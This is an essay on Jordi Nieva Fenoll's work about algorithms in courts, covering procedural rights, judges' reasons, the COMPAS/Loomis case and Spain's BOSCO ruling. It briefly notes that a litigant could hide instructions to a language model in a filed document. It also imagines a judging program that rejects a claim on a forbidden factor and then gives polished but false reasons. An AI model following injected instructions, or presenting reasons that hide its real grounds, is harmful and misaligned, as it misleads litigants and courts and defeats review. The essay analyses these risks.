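# Jordi Nieva Fenoll on due process and the algorithms used in courts

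## Nieva Fenoll's work and the procedural rights at stake

Jordi Nieva Fenoll (Barcelona, 1970) has held a chair of procedural law at the University of Barcelona since 2011. Procedural law is the rules for how courts conduct a case, such as who may sue, what counts as proof and when a judgment becomes final. His earlier books, listed in the Max Planck Institute Luxembourg's *Professor Jordi Nieva-Fenoll*, dealt with evidence, appeals and the finality of judgments. Since 2018 he has also asked what happens to people's rights in court when a judicial algorithm helps the court decide or decides in its place. A judicial algorithm can be anything from a case-law search engine to a program that issues judgments.

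Nieva Fenoll's work on the subject began with his book *Inteligencia artificial y proceso judicial* (2018) ("Artificial intelligence and the judicial process"). Its six chapters cover court paperwork, the psychology of judges, interim measures, the assessment of evidence, the judgment and human rights. The Chilean lawyer Arturo Onfray Vivanco (2019) reviewed it chapter by chapter in *Recesiones bibliográficas* and picked out a sentence that conveys its tone: artificial intelligence does not hand down judgments, at least not usually, and only helps to do so.

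Nieva Fenoll followed with two articles in 2022. *Inteligencia artificial y proceso judicial*, published in May, reuses the book's title, adds a subtitle about a technological halt on the road, and reviews how little had changed in the courts. *Technology and fundamental rights in the judicial process* (2022) goes through the procedural rights one by one. In April 2023 he published a darker piece on private companies and the loss of public control over justice, with a six-phase plan for the state to build its own system. That piece was republished as *Inteligencia artificial y justicia* (2024).

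Nieva Fenoll's texts mix demands, predictions and hypothetical scenarios, which readers need to tell apart. He demands that the parties be able to learn how an algorithm works, and he predicts that fewer people will work in the courts. Long stretches of the 2022 article on rights describe an imagined court with no human judge, which he explores without proposing it.

### Three conditions and three rights

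Nieva Fenoll takes his standard for a fair judgment from Michele Taruffo, an Italian scholar of procedure with whom he founded the series in which the 2018 book appeared. For Taruffo, a judgment is fair when it meets all of three conditions: the court has found the facts correctly, applied the law properly and respected due process, meaning the parties' procedural rights. Even if software established facts and applied statutes better than every judge, its judgments would still be unfair if the parties had no way to answer it. The familiar defence of court software, that it makes fewer errors than people do, therefore addresses at most the first two conditions.

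Nieva Fenoll adopts this test without arguing for it. Someone who values procedure only because it makes correct results more likely could treat the third condition as a means to the other two, and would judge a very accurate machine more favorably.

Lawyers have never agreed on a list of procedural rights. They inherited Latin maxims such as *audiatur et altera pars* (hear the other side too), the "lawful judgment" of Magna Carta, several amendments to the US Constitution, and later catalogues that overlap but differ. Nieva Fenoll sorts these rights into three groups, covering the right to an independent judge, the right of defence and the right to res judicata. The grouping goes back to the 2018 book, from which Onfray Vivanco quotes it.

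The right to an independent judge protects the parties from a court that decides under outside influence. The classic example is government pressure, but Nieva Fenoll also includes pressure from the press, social networks and the prevailing opinion among fellow judges. He treats impartiality, which textbooks usually cover separately, as part of the same right, because partiality nearly always stems from affection or hatred, and outside pressure also works through emotion, often fear. On this view, independence and impartiality both serve to keep emotion from swaying the judge.

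The right of defence is by far the largest of the three. It covers all the guarantees that let people put their case with a reasonable expectation of winning. These include free access to the courts, public proceedings, a chance to correct one's own procedural mistakes, and a decision without undue delay, since protection that arrives too late is useless. The parties may make allegations, offer evidence and exercise contradiction, the term in continental procedure for a party's right to know and answer whatever may be used against it. The court must give reasons (*motivación* in Spanish) for its findings of fact and its application of the law. The right also covers enforcement of the judgment, appeal, equality between the parties and legal assistance.

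Nieva Fenoll argues that the defence loses its effect if any of these is missing. The items depend on one another, since a party can hardly appeal against a decision without reasons or contradict material it has never seen.

The presumption of innocence is harder to place in this scheme. Nieva Fenoll ties it mainly to independence because he thinks it arose to protect judges from the social prejudice that an accused person must be guilty, but he also gives it a role in evidence. In the 2018 book, he had grouped it with privacy under a separate heading.

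Res judicata is the rule that courts may not retry a matter that a court has finally decided. Nieva Fenoll traces it to the Code of Hammurabi, under which a judge who altered a sealed judgment had to pay up to twelve times the sum at stake and was permanently removed from office. He expects software to clearly help courts spot repeated cases, because large databases that check one another could flag any final judgment incompatible with a new claim.

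He cites no working system, so this is a prediction. It is plausible, but finding the earlier judgment is easier than deciding whether it concerns the same matter as the new claim, which is a question of law. Suppose a person sues over a piece of property, loses, and then sues again on the ground that long possession has made them its owner. Lawyers can argue over whether this is the old dispute or a new one. Nieva Fenoll writes that the law at present somewhat drastically bars the second claim. A program would need the answer in advance, so legislators would have to settle once and for all what counts as decided, but he advises them against absolutely inflexible criteria.

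### Rights made for human judges

Nieva Fenoll's work on AI builds on the observation that procedural rights are mostly remedies for the weaknesses of human judges. Rules on independence exist because judges feel fear, ambition and sympathy. Much of the right of defence exists because judges tire and lose concentration, so the parties need ways of securing their full attention. A machine does not tire or feel fear. In *Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Rights in the Judicial Process*, a short English summary of the argument, Nieva Fenoll adds that these rights are much older than AI, which is one reason the two are hard to reconcile.

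Nieva Fenoll still considers these rights necessary, but he thinks the weakness moves from the judge to whoever sets up the machine, whether that is the programmer, the company that employs the programmer, or the government department that pays the company. Legal systems have spent centuries building guarantees around judges, such as appointment procedures and grounds for disqualification, but have built nothing comparable around software engineers. He therefore wants lawyers to "reorient" the protection so that concerns about independence apply to the people who write the algorithm. He also thinks the defence should be able to examine how the algorithm works, especially because he expects judges' written reasons to become shorter.

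This argument is persuasive about independence, but less so when he applies it to an imagined court without a human judge. He suggests that the same application could investigate a crime and then judge it, with no public prosecutor, because a machine has no impartiality that investigating could compromise. But he has just argued that partiality can enter through the programmer. If so, a program that both accuses and judges would carry the same bias through the whole case, and the old reason for separating the two functions still applies.

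The observation also has a limit, which follows from Nieva Fenoll's own work. In his conclusions he describes procedural rights as a shield for citizens against the enormous power of the state. Citizens would still need that protection if judges were perfectly attentive, and a defendant facing prison would still have a claim to be heard. Machines also have weaknesses. In the article on the technological halt, Nieva Fenoll warns of a tool that learns from past convictions, contributes to further convictions of the same groups, and then learns from those. He likens this to the worst form of confirmation bias.

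Other Spanish scholars would add a new right rather than apply existing ones to software. Miguel de Asis Pulido (2023), in *Hacia un derecho al debido proceso tecnológico*, argues that the spread of digital and AI tools in the courts calls for a right to "technological due process". A defendant can already invoke the right of defence in any court that recognises it and ask the judge to apply it to a program. A new right could specify more exactly what the parties are entitled to when courts use software, but it would have to be enacted first.

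### Assistance and replacement

Nieva Fenoll distinguishes between assistance, where AI advises a human judge, who decides, and replacement, where AI decides without a human judge. How far the rights need redirecting depends on which of these the software does.

Nieva Fenoll's plainest example of assistance is the case-law search engine. A judge types in a subject, and the program selects some decisions as relevant and ranks others lower. The judge remains free to decide, but has probably read only the top results. The ranking can therefore cause a minority line of cases to fade or an eccentric one to spread. Risk-assessment tools such as COMPAS, a US program that estimates how likely an offender is to commit new crimes, influence the judge more directly. Both kinds of tool only make proposals, but he fears that a strong enough proposal turns the judgment into the work of the person who configured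 the tool.

As an example of where an algorithm could replace the judge, Nieva Fenoll points to payment orders, a simplified procedure for collecting debts. In the version he sketches, the creditor enters the debtor's name and the sum in an app and uploads the document that proves the debt. The app then issues an order to pay. If the debtor objects, the case goes to court in the ordinary way; otherwise, the matter is closed. Procedures that now take months or years could end within about ten days, and debtors in bad faith could no longer use them to delay payment. He considers the danger minimal because these claims are nearly identical and mostly go unopposed. In the 2023 article he goes further, saying that judges stopped being involved in the most repetitive matters decades ago, because office staff handle the whole file, including the judgment.

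He therefore insists that courts may automate procedure but not judging, except in truly repetitive cases. Going further would replace the justice of judges with the justice of programmers. This limit depends on which cases count as repetitive. Nieva Fenoll himself finds it somewhat frightening that judges already reuse stock passages when they order detention before trial, so habit among judges cannot be what makes a case suitable for automation. Unopposed evictions, which he considers safe to automate, are not obviously safe either. Tenants may stay silent because they never received the papers or did not understand them. He also warns in the same article that a machine will treat cases that look identical in the same way, even when the people involved have different social and economic circumstances, and this warning seems especially relevant to evictions.

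The limits of assistance are also unclear. Spanish legislation, as quoted by the lawyers' association UIA (2024), defines an "assisted" court action as one in which the court's information system generates a complete or partial draft of a complex document that can serve as the basis for a decision. Under this definition, a judge who signs a complete draft after a quick look has received assistance.

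A recent disciplinary case shows that a judge's penalty can depend on whether the use of AI is classed as support or replacement. According to Zol FM's *CGPJ multa a juez por usar ChatGPT en una sentencia*, the official in charge of the proceedings held that a judge had used AI as a partial substitute for judging, and proposed a fifteen-day suspension and a fine. The disciplinary committee of the General Council of the Judiciary, the body that governs Spain's judges, considered the same conduct to be support and ruled out the heavier penalty.

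### The standstill of 2022 and its end

In one of his two 2022 articles, on the technological halt, Nieva Fenoll argued that AI in the courts had stalled. He wrote that risk tools worked badly, facial recognition made too many mistakes, and online dispute platforms did little more than send automatic replies to predictable complaints. He blamed poorly directed investment and the trouble lawyers and programmers have understanding each other. He also blamed a shortage of data, because judges often decide by intuition and cannot say precisely why they believe a witness. He suspected a standstill (*parón*) in the technology itself as well, and described AI as able only to look back at the data it already held. He ended by saying that his warnings were meant for when the technology sped up again.

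OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by April 2023 Nieva Fenoll was writing that general use of AI in the courts was not so far off. He also warned against loading every past judgment into a system and letting it produce rulings the way ChatGPT produces text, because he thought this would reproduce old errors and stop case law from developing.

Institutions have since had to deal with the use of generative AI, software that writes new text on request, in the courts. In 2025 the Council of Europe issued guidelines on its use in the administration of justice. In January 2026 Spain's official gazette, the BOE (2026), published an instruction from the General Council of the Judiciary on how judges may use AI. The Spanish bar's summary, *NOTAS RESUMEN DE LA INCTRUCCION 2 26 IA EN LA FUNCION JURISDICCIONAL* (Abogacía Española, 2026), confirms that the instruction covers generative tools.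 Mihalovich and Johnson (2026) report in *Jueces de California están probando un nuevo asistente judicial con inteligencia artificial* that judges in California are testing an AI assistant and that litigants will not know whether it is reviewing their case. In *Boletín Inteligencia Artificial*, a bulletin from a Spanish judges' association, Montalbán Losada, Piñeiro Vilas and Serrano (2026) treat AI help with drafting as already present and ask only how to integrate it.

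The standstill thesis was out of date almost as soon as it appeared, though Nieva Fenoll had qualified it. One of his forecasts in the same article held up well. He saw the drafting of legal documents as the exception to the general slowness and expected the tools to spread from law firms to the courts before long. His description of software as able only to repeat its database has held up less well.

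Generative AI also complicates Nieva Fenoll's central remedy, legal oversight of programmers. Such oversight is easiest when a programmer has chosen the criteria, as with a formula that weighs prior arrests. But nobody writes out a language model's criteria for a good judgment, which emerge from training on enormous quantities of text. Nieva Fenoll partly anticipated this problem in 2022, when he noted that a tool's decisions can shift as it takes in new data and that its programmers may be unable to prevent it.

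## The duty to give reasons when a machine helps to decide

Courts must explain their decisions to the parties, whatever tools they use to reach them. In Spain, article 120.3 of the Constitution imposes this duty. Nieva Fenoll sees it as both part of the right of defence and a restraint on judges. In a passage from his 2018 book quoted by Onfray Vivanco, he describes giving reasons as extremely useful for the defence and for preventing arbitrary decisions, which he considers essential in a democratic state.

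In the 2023 article, Nieva Fenoll writes that people have let judges decide partly on personal criteria because the judge is one of them, a human being who draws on experience. They control the judge through statutes, which apply even when the judge would have preferred another rule, and by requiring reasons. He doubts that anyone can ask much more of a human judge, but he thinks we have to go "much further" with an AI application. Even so, he expects the reasons to get shorter when a machine takes part.

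### Why the reasons might shrink

In 2018 Nieva Fenoll raised the possibility that decision-makers might stop giving reasons for their decisions, especially in administrative matters. He thought the practice would survive but would obviously decline over the years. As courts come to trust a tool, judges will explain only what does not depend on it. Onfray Vivanco compares this to spell-checkers and translation software, which have improved a great deal but still leave the user some work.

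Nieva Fenoll goes further in the 2022 article on rights, where he imagines a court that AI controls completely. He does not expect such a court to give reasons in today's style. The citizen would get a "very plain and simple explanation", with references that are hard to refute. Anyone challenging the result would have to attack the algorithm's internal workings, because there would be no judge's reasons to attack.

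By 2023 Nieva Fenoll expected that ticks on a standard form would one day replace lawyers' long pleadings. The only reasoning left would be that the statute applies because the proven facts match the situation it describes. Courts would write reasons as we know them only in the most complex cases.

These are forecasts, and he can consistently value a right while expecting it to shrink. But the 2023 forecast is harder to reconcile with his defence of the duty, because in it he describes what would probably follow if a state adopted his own proposals, and he expresses no regret about it.

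He could reply that simple cases need little explanation. Bonsignore Fouquet, in *Sobre inteligencia artificial, decisiones judiciales y vacíos de argumentación*, gives the example of a speeding fine, where the only reasoning needed is the finding that the driver broke the limit. Cabrera Fernández (2024), in *Aplicación de la Inteligencia Artificial a la toma de decisiones judiciales*, thinks AI tools' inability to give reasons limits how far they can replace judges. But she leaves open the possibility of digital courts that give no reasons in simple cases of the kind that people could also handle mechanically on paper.

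A case often looks simple until somebody explains why it is not. Suppose a tenant has stopped paying because the landlord agreed orally to deduct the cost of a repair from the rent. If the only question on the form is whether the tenant paid, the correct answer is no, the case counts as simple, and the short explanation leaves out the agreement. Nieva Fenoll partly addresses this by proposing that judges be able to halt an automated case when they notice that it is different, with a system of alerts to help them. That works only if the unusual fact gets into the file. Short reasons therefore seem compatible with the duty where the parties could object in their own words, and much less so where they could only tick boxes.

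In *El dilema del razonamiento, motivación y decisión judicial algorítmica (IA)*, Barona Vilar follows Taruffo in holding that reasons also let society check how its courts behave. For thousands of unopposed debt claims, a published rule and regular statistics might do this as well as a paragraph of reasons in each file, but they would not help an individual debtor if the rule produced the wrong result in that case.

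The 2022 idea of challenging the algorithm instead of the reasons has a similar gap. A party who knows how a program weighs documents in general still cannot tell whether the program took account of a particular receipt. Elsewhere in that article, Nieva Fenoll suggests that what AI proposes would be "duly motivated, even with statistical support". But a statistic about past cases shows the losing party only what courts usually do, and he expects that party to argue that its own case is different. To do so, the party must know which features of the case the program treated as decisive, which a statement of reasons would normally include.

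### What is wrong with human reasons

Nieva Fenoll's tolerance of shorter reasons is easier to understand given his low opinion of the reasons judges write now. In the article on the technological halt, he complains that judges fill their decisions with passages lifted from case-law databases. For witnesses, courts rely on *inmediación*, the principle that the judge who decides must have seen and heard the evidence in person. He says that some courts use it almost as a magic wand, without any reference to rationality.

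Judges have long drawn conclusions from people's demeanor. Nieva Fenoll quotes the *Partidas*, the medieval Castilian law code, which told judges to question a suspicious witness about the weather and people's clothes, and to look for signs in the witness's face. He also quotes, with horror, a 2014 order from an investigating court in Santiago de Compostela, which recorded that a suspect had been calm during a search and broke down as the officers approached the room where the crime had supposedly taken place.

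His deeper complaint is that judges often sense what really happened, settle on the result that seems just, and then adjust their reasons to reach it. The higher court may review the case just as intuitively, and even a badly founded judgment stands if its reasons look acceptable. Judges often could not state their true grounds even if they tried. Nieva Fenoll wants law to follow medicine, which stopped relying on the doctor's "clinical eye" once it had diagnostic tests.

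Bonsignore Fouquet defends judges on this point with a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, or how somebody came to an idea, and the context of justification, or how the idea holds up against accepted standards. A judge's hunch is about as informative as the patterns a neural network detects. But the law requires the judge to give an argument that fits the decision into the legal order, not to defend the hunch. Having to produce that argument filters out at least the most blatant arbitrariness.

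This is a good answer when the judge has chosen between two readings of a statute, since anyone can check the argument against the text. It is weaker when the judge has assessed a witness's credibility, because the written reason is often the judge's impression of the witness, and the appeal court was not present for the testimony.

### Questionnaires instead of old judgments

To find out what judges really rely on, Nieva Fenoll proposes that judges and court clerks fill in questionnaires about their decisions, ideally in every case but at first only in a selection. This is part of his plan for court software built by the state. A judge would record why one interpretation of the law seemed better than another, why a witness was believable, or why an expert report was convincing. Nieva Fenoll expects the answers to reveal much more than judgments usually do. He admits that the questionnaires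 will be hard to design and asks legal scholars to help. He also thinks judges will need psychologists to help them understand their own decisions.

Judges who cannot say why they believed a witness will not gain that insight from a form, and may simply give a second set of tidy justifications. The questionnaire would probably work better if its questions covered circumstances that others can check, such as lighting or contradictions between statements, and if several judges answered separately about the same file.

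The questionnaires also raise a problem for the defence. The answers, which Nieva Fenoll presents as raw material for engineers, would also be evidence about the judgment. A judge might write on the form that a witness's tears were persuasive, while the judgment mentions only that the testimony agreed with the documents. The losing party would want to see that form. But if the parties can read the forms, judges will fill them in as guardedly as they write judgments, and if they can't, the court's real grounds will be stored in a database where the parties cannot contest them.

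He warns against a ChatGPT-style system fed with every past judgment for the same reason. It would learn from the written reasons, including the pasted passages and the arguments that judges fitted to a result. He thinks inherited errors and prejudices would make many of its rulings ridiculous, and that none would offer anything inventive or suited to the individual case. He had already written in 2018 that artificial intelligence tends to "fossilise" decisions.

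The worry about old errors is the stronger part of this argument. As Nieva Fenoll points out in his article on the technological halt, courts rarely discover which of their past findings of fact were wrong, so nobody could remove the wrong ones from the training material.

Using AI to draft judgments would not necessarily freeze the law. Nieva Fenoll describes the output as a collection of cut-and-paste passages, but a judge could ask a language model for the best case against a settled line of decisions and get something useful. The danger comes from the task he describes, predicting what courts would decide, because a program built for that will tend to follow past decisions, however original its wording. If busy judges sign the first draft, the law will stand still. This can also happen without AI, and he thinks copying and pasting has already caused it to some extent.

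### Whether a machine's output can be a reason

Some legal scholars see a more fundamental problem than the training material. Barona Vilar holds that these systems calculate probabilities from past decisions and do not think, so their answers contain no legal reasoning. A judge interprets the rule, weighs the two parties' opposing arguments and justifies a choice between them. The machine produces what she calls a mathematised justification, which outwardly resembles that process.

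She thinks an AI that decides a case performs the judicial function, even though it skips the steps of a human decision, and that the law would have to adapt its guarantees to AI, including the duty to give reasons. She accepts automation for repetitive matters such as traffic fines and consumer claims, but not for criminal cases or others that need individual analysis. In practice, her position is fairly close to Nieva Fenoll's.

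Bonsignore Fouquet illustrates the objection with a spam filter, which classifies a message as junk because its words resemble those of earlier junk. This does not explain why the message is unwanted. A judging program might work the same way, associating certain circumstances with an outcome, such as conviction, and then associating that outcome with the arguments judges usually give for it.

He then supposes that the program imitates a judge's arguments so well that nobody can tell them apart. He calls this passing the "Toulmin test", after Stephen Toulmin, a philosopher who analysed the parts of an argument. Even then he has doubts, because a judge who gives reasons is committed to their being right and can be held responsible for them, and because a trial is an exchange between people who owe each other respect as equals. But he concedes that if only the content of the reasons mattered,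 a program that passed the test could do the job.

That concession has become more important now that language models write fluent legal prose. An argument generated statistically can still be a good one, since an appeal court can check a citation or an inference whoever wrote it. But its origin raises doubt about whether it had anything to do with the result. The program Bonsignore Fouquet imagines reaches the outcome first, then adds arguments because they have accompanied similar outcomes before.

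Such a program could reject a claim because of the claimant's neighbourhood, which the law does not allow it to consider, and then give faultless reasons about time limits. The claimant's appeal would address the time limits and miss the real cause. One way to detect this is to run the same file twice, changing only the address. If the outcome changes and neither set of reasons mentions the neighbourhood, the stated reasons are not the real ones. A litigant who has only the judgment cannot run this test.

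If Nieva Fenoll is right about human judges, they also give reasons that are not their real ones, so it would be unfair to criticize only machines for this. But a program shared by many courts would repeat the same prejudice in all of them, not just in one judge's cases, and would hide it behind well-written reasons every time.

### An example: the credible witness

Suppose a woman testifies that she saw the defendant leave a shop after a robbery, at night, from across the street. The court believes her and has to say why.

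A judge working alone might rely on impressions of the witnesses. Nieva Fenoll reproduces one trial court's account, which Spain's Supreme Court quoted in a judgment of March 2022. The trial court recorded that three witnesses had testified "with visible sincerity and spontaneity", that some of what they said was moving, and that they showed clear signs of tiredness after hours of questioning. The defence can reply that sincere people make mistakes, but it cannot refute an impression. It could challenge the reasoning much more easily if the judge had written that a street lamp stood beside the shop door and that a camera confirmed the time.

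If a judge cites a score from a tool, the reasoning lacks the step from the evidence to the conclusion. Bonsignore Fouquet calls such gaps "argumentation voids". He developed the idea for scores that predict reoffending, but it applies equally well to credibility scores. The court can only fill the gap by appealing to authority, for instance by saying that experts have validated the tool. A good record of accuracy would make the score useful, but he doubts that usefulness is enough to justify a decision when nobody knows how the tool arrived at the score. Programs designed to be interpretable would reduce the problem.

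Nieva Fenoll has in mind a different kind of tool, one that would prompt the judge to consider how far away the witness stood, how much light there was, whether she had been drinking or was under stress, whether she had a motive to lie and whether other evidence supported her account. The judge would enter an assessment of each point, and the tool would not predict whether the witness was credible. The defence could then dispute the judge's assessment of the distance or the lighting. This is clearly better than judging a witness by how sincere she looks.

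In 2022 Nieva Fenoll was willing to let the tool help write the reasons as well, but in 2023 he insisted that it must not produce evaluations that the judge can copy. The 2023 position is safer because it leaves the evaluation to the judge. If the tool also helps write the reasons, a judge who already believes a witness on a hunch could fill in the boxes to match that belief and let the software turn them into a persuasive paragraph.

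Finally, suppose the program decides alone. It rates the witness as credible and generates a paragraph about the lamp, the distance and the camera. This may look like the most thorough justification so far. The defence can check each fact in it but cannot find out whether those facts determined the result, and there is no judge who heard the witness and is accountable for believing her.

In the 2023 article, Nieva Fenoll says that the tool is not there to establish a witness's credibility. In the fully automated court he imagined in 2022, the question would seldom come up, because documents and expert reports would have replaced most witnesses, and psychologists would probably assess victims' testimony. A defendant whose case still depended on one person's word would have to contest the program itself.

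## Access to the algorithm and the right of defence

In his 2018 book, Nieva Fenoll warned that the defence can suffer when litigants do not know a tool's algorithms, because a party can contest a program only if it can find out how the program works. In 2022 he wrote that the algorithm "must be disclosed, in any case", or justice would become even more arcane than it already is. In the sixth and last phase of his 2023 plan, the state declassifies the algorithms after building its own system.

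### The argument for disclosure

Nieva Fenoll argues from the right of defence that litigants and their lawyers must know what they are facing, because otherwise they cannot answer it. They accept less than full knowledge with a human judge because statutes and written reasons keep the judge in check. There is no such check on a program whose workings are secret. He concludes that the tool must be predictable and controllable, above all so that people can prevent manipulation and correct errors.

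This argument would still allow a team of government auditors to control a secret program that the parties never see. Ruling that out requires the parties' right of contradiction, which de Luis García (2023), in *Justicia, inteligencia artificial y derecho de defensa*, extends to every element of fact or law that may influence the decision. A secret risk score breaches this right even if an auditor has found it accurate, because the person it affects cannot answer it.

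Companies usually refuse to disclose their algorithms on grounds of intellectual property, which Nieva Fenoll calls an excuse. He argues that a public body should build the tool, since it would have no reason to refuse. This would avoid the conflict for future tools, but it does not help a defendant whose court already uses a private one. In such cases, De Luis García agrees with the Spanish criminal lawyer Martínez Garay that nobody should do business at the expense of defendants' procedural guarantees.

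Nieva Fenoll also sees no national security reason to keep the algorithms secret, because the justice system is a public service and not a secret society. He concedes that nobody can check an algorithm at a glance, and asks only that technical review always be possible.

### COMPAS and Eric Loomis

Nieva Fenoll's main example of a secret tool is COMPAS, the US risk-assessment program. He writes that it uses 137 items about an offender, including sensitive ones such as place of origin, social environment and political opinions. He probably overstates what goes into the risk score. A COMPAS report also contains a separate assessment of needs such as housing and employment, according to the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). The risk scores are based largely on criminal history, according to the developer's guide, which the court cites.

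Prosecutors in Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis with five offences connected with a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included COMPAS scores for pretrial, general and violent reoffending, and all three were high-risk. The judge cited the assessment, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, when ruling out probation. The two sentences totalled six years in prison and five under supervision.

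Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, treated its method as a trade secret. Loomis could see his scores and 21 questions and answers about his record, including that he had been arrested twelve times, but not how the program weighed the answers or turned them into a score. His lawyer, Rosenberg (2016), argued that this secrecy prevented a defendant from challenging the tool's scientific validity. A defence expert testified that the judge did not know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

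The Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld Loomis's sentence in July 2016, and no justice dissented. It reasoned that he could check the answers on the list and argue that other information proved the scores wrong. The trial judge had seen only the same report that Loomis had.

The court did attach conditions. Judges may not use a risk score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. The score may not be the deciding factor in whether the offender can live safely under supervision in the community, and the judge must explain what else independently supports the sentence. Any report with a COMPAS score must also carry written warnings:

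- The company has kept the weighting of the factors secret.
- The scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.
- The program compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin.
- Its purpose was to help the prison and probation authorities, not sentencing judges.

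These warnings may make a judge more careful, but they give defendants no new information to use in their defence. In the dispute over gender, for example, Loomis believed that COMPAS counted being male as a risk factor, while the state maintained that it only compared men with other men. The two sides could not agree on what the program did because its workings were secret, and the court approved the use of gender without settling the question.

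In a footnote, Nieva Fenoll complains that the case somehow left aside the real problem: whoever sets the algorithm in effect writes the judgment. The criticism is largely fair. The court examined how accurate the score was and how much the judge had relied on it, but not who had chosen the factors or by what authority. It did at least try to keep the decision with the judge by demanding independent reasons. But that safeguard is hard to verify, since nobody can test the trial judge's later statement that the sentence would have been exactly the same without COMPAS.

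Like Bonsignore Fouquet, de Luis García thinks a score alone is not a sufficient reason for a decision, and she wants judges to give their reasons whether they follow a tool or depart from it. She also warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Prosecutors can show this bias too, for example by changing what they ask for because of a score. Disclosing the algorithm would not be enough to prevent it, since people can trust a published formula just as blindly.

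### The figures on COMPAS and what followed

The best-known figures on COMPAS come from *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, a study of defendants in Broward County, Florida, that Larson, Mattu, Kirchner and Angwin of the news organisation ProPublica published in May 2016. Among those who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 44.9 percent of Black defendants and 23.5 percent of white defendants as higher-risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28.0 percent of Black defendants and 47.7 percent of white defendants as lower-risk.

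Northpointe disputed the analysis, noting that a given score corresponded to roughly the same rate of reoffending in both groups. Researchers soon proved that an imperfect tool generally cannot meet both standards of fairness when the groups' recorded rates of reoffending differ. Someone therefore has to choose between the standards, which supports Nieva Fenoll's point about the power of whoever sets the algorithm.

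Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, found that COMPAS was right about 65 percent of the time. Groups of untrained people recruited online, who read short descriptions of the defendants, were right about 67 percent of the time, as was a simple formula that used only age and the number of previous convictions. These results are weak evidence of what newer models could do, but they weaken the case for secrecy, because a court could have used the simple formula without losing accuracy.

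The US Supreme Court never ruled on the secrecy question. It declined to hear the case in June 2017, which left the Wisconsin ruling in place (SCOTUSblog, *Loomis v. Wisconsin*).

### What the defence would need to see

Suppose a 23-year-old man is awaiting trial for burglary, and a program rates him high-risk. The program adds two points for each earlier arrest and three for being under 25, and a score of ten or more counts as high-risk. His file lists four earlier arrests, so he scores eleven.

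His lawyer checks the inputs and finds that one of the arrests was of another man with the same name. Loomis could have corrected an error like this. But the lawyer needs the weights to see that the correction lowers the defendant's score to nine points, so that he is no longer high-risk. Knowing the weights also lets the lawyer challenge them, for instance by asking why an arrest that led to no charge counts as much as one that led to a conviction.

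The comparison group matters even when the arithmetic is right. Suppose 60 percent of the high-risk people in the program's sample were arrested again within two years. If the sample came from a heavily policed city, and only 35 percent of people with the same score are rearrested in the defendant's town, the label overstates the defendant's risk to the judge even though every fact in the file is true. To show this, the defence needs to know where the sample came from, how old it is and whether "reoffending" meant a new arrest or a new conviction.

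Errors can also enter the data before anyone writes a formula. San Miguel Caso (2023), in *Inteligencia artificial y algoritmos*, points out that a sample can become less representative over time and that the people who label the data make mistakes. Disclosure of the algorithm must therefore include records of the data.

### Facts and profiles

Even a fully disclosed score would be the wrong basis for a conviction. Nieva Fenoll argues that nobody should be convicted for having a certain profile, and that the court must establish what the person did. He expects the presumption of innocence to matter more as risk programs spread, because they tempt people to judge defendants out of dislike for their personalities.

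In the 2018 book, Nieva Fenoll gave the example of an alcoholic accused of homicide. Alcoholics may be more prone to violence, but that does not show that the accused committed the killing. At most, the court could use the predisposition later, when estimating the risk of reoffending. He wanted such patterns kept out of the criminal investigation as well.

The Supreme Court of Wisconsin quotes an example from the state's own prison and probation authority. An offender who is young and unemployed, was first arrested early in life and has failed under supervision before will score medium or high for risk of violence, even if they have never committed a violent offence.

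The principle is clear for verdicts but harder to apply to detention before trial, when the law still presumes the defendant innocent but the judge has to predict whether he will flee or commit another crime. Judges also make this prediction without software, often on a hunch, so the objection cannot be to prediction itself. In 2023 Nieva Fenoll settled on a compromise that lets judges use the tool for ideas but does not let it determine whether anyone goes to prison. The man in the burglary example would still want to see the tool's weights, because its suggestion can lead the judge to keep him in jail.

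### Appeals and lawyers in a court without judges

Disclosure would matter even more in the fully automated court that Nieva Fenoll imagined in 2022, where appellants could challenge only the algorithm. They would argue that the program had followed the wrong statute or line of cases if appealing on the law, or that their case differed from the past ones in the database if appealing on the facts. Nieva Fenoll admits that a machine's decision would not be easy to contest.

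Nieva Fenoll expects supreme courts to disappear in this scenario. The program would contain the law, its legislative history and the legislators' aims, so a supreme court would have nothing to add and its role would return to the legislature. In 2018 he had expected high courts to survive by concentrating on new questions, while software handled matters that merely followed precedent. The earlier forecast is more convincing, because if every court ran the same program, one misreading of a statute would affect every case, and someone would need the authority to declare it a misreading.

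For complex cases, Nieva Fenoll imagines programs acting as lawyers before a program acting as judge. The lawyers' programs would analyse the law and the evidence as the judge's does, but with a bias toward their clients that the judge's program would have to detect. In the most predictable cases, the court's own application might supply the defence by default, which would make justice cheaper. Elegant pleading would have no effect, and he remarks that not even Plato could have imagined eliminating the dangers of rhetoric in this way. Language models have made his forecast about rhetoric doubtful, because their answers can change with the wording of a text, and a party could hide instructions to the model in a document it files.

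Nieva Fenoll also sees little value in oral argument once the evidence is in, since the machine would then decide. The parties could still read and answer each other's claims and documents, so part of contradiction would survive, but they would lose their chance to correct a misunderstanding before judgment. A tenant's lawyer, for example, could no longer explain at the end of a hearing that two seemingly duplicate receipts are for different months. A court could preserve this chance by having the program issue a provisional decision that the parties may answer. The loss would be more serious if the court's own application supplied the defence, because it would probably miss the same things as the program that judges.

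### The BOSCO ruling

In September 2025 Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to hand over a program's source code, the text its programmers wrote. The Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025) concerned BOSCO, which checks whether people qualify for a discount on their electricity bills. Civio, a Spanish foundation, had asked the responsible ministry for information about how BOSCO worked. The state's transparency council had granted access to the technical specification and the test results, but not the code.

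Two lower courts sided with the government. They held that the state's software enjoys intellectual property protection like anyone else's. They also accepted a technical report warning that attackers could study the code for unknown weaknesses and use them to reach tax and social security data, or records identifying victims of gender violence. They thought applicants already had enough protection because a court could still review whether the final decision was lawful. The Wisconsin court had similarly told Loomis that he could challenge the result. In both cases, the person affected would have to show that the program's answer is wrong without knowing how the program reached it.

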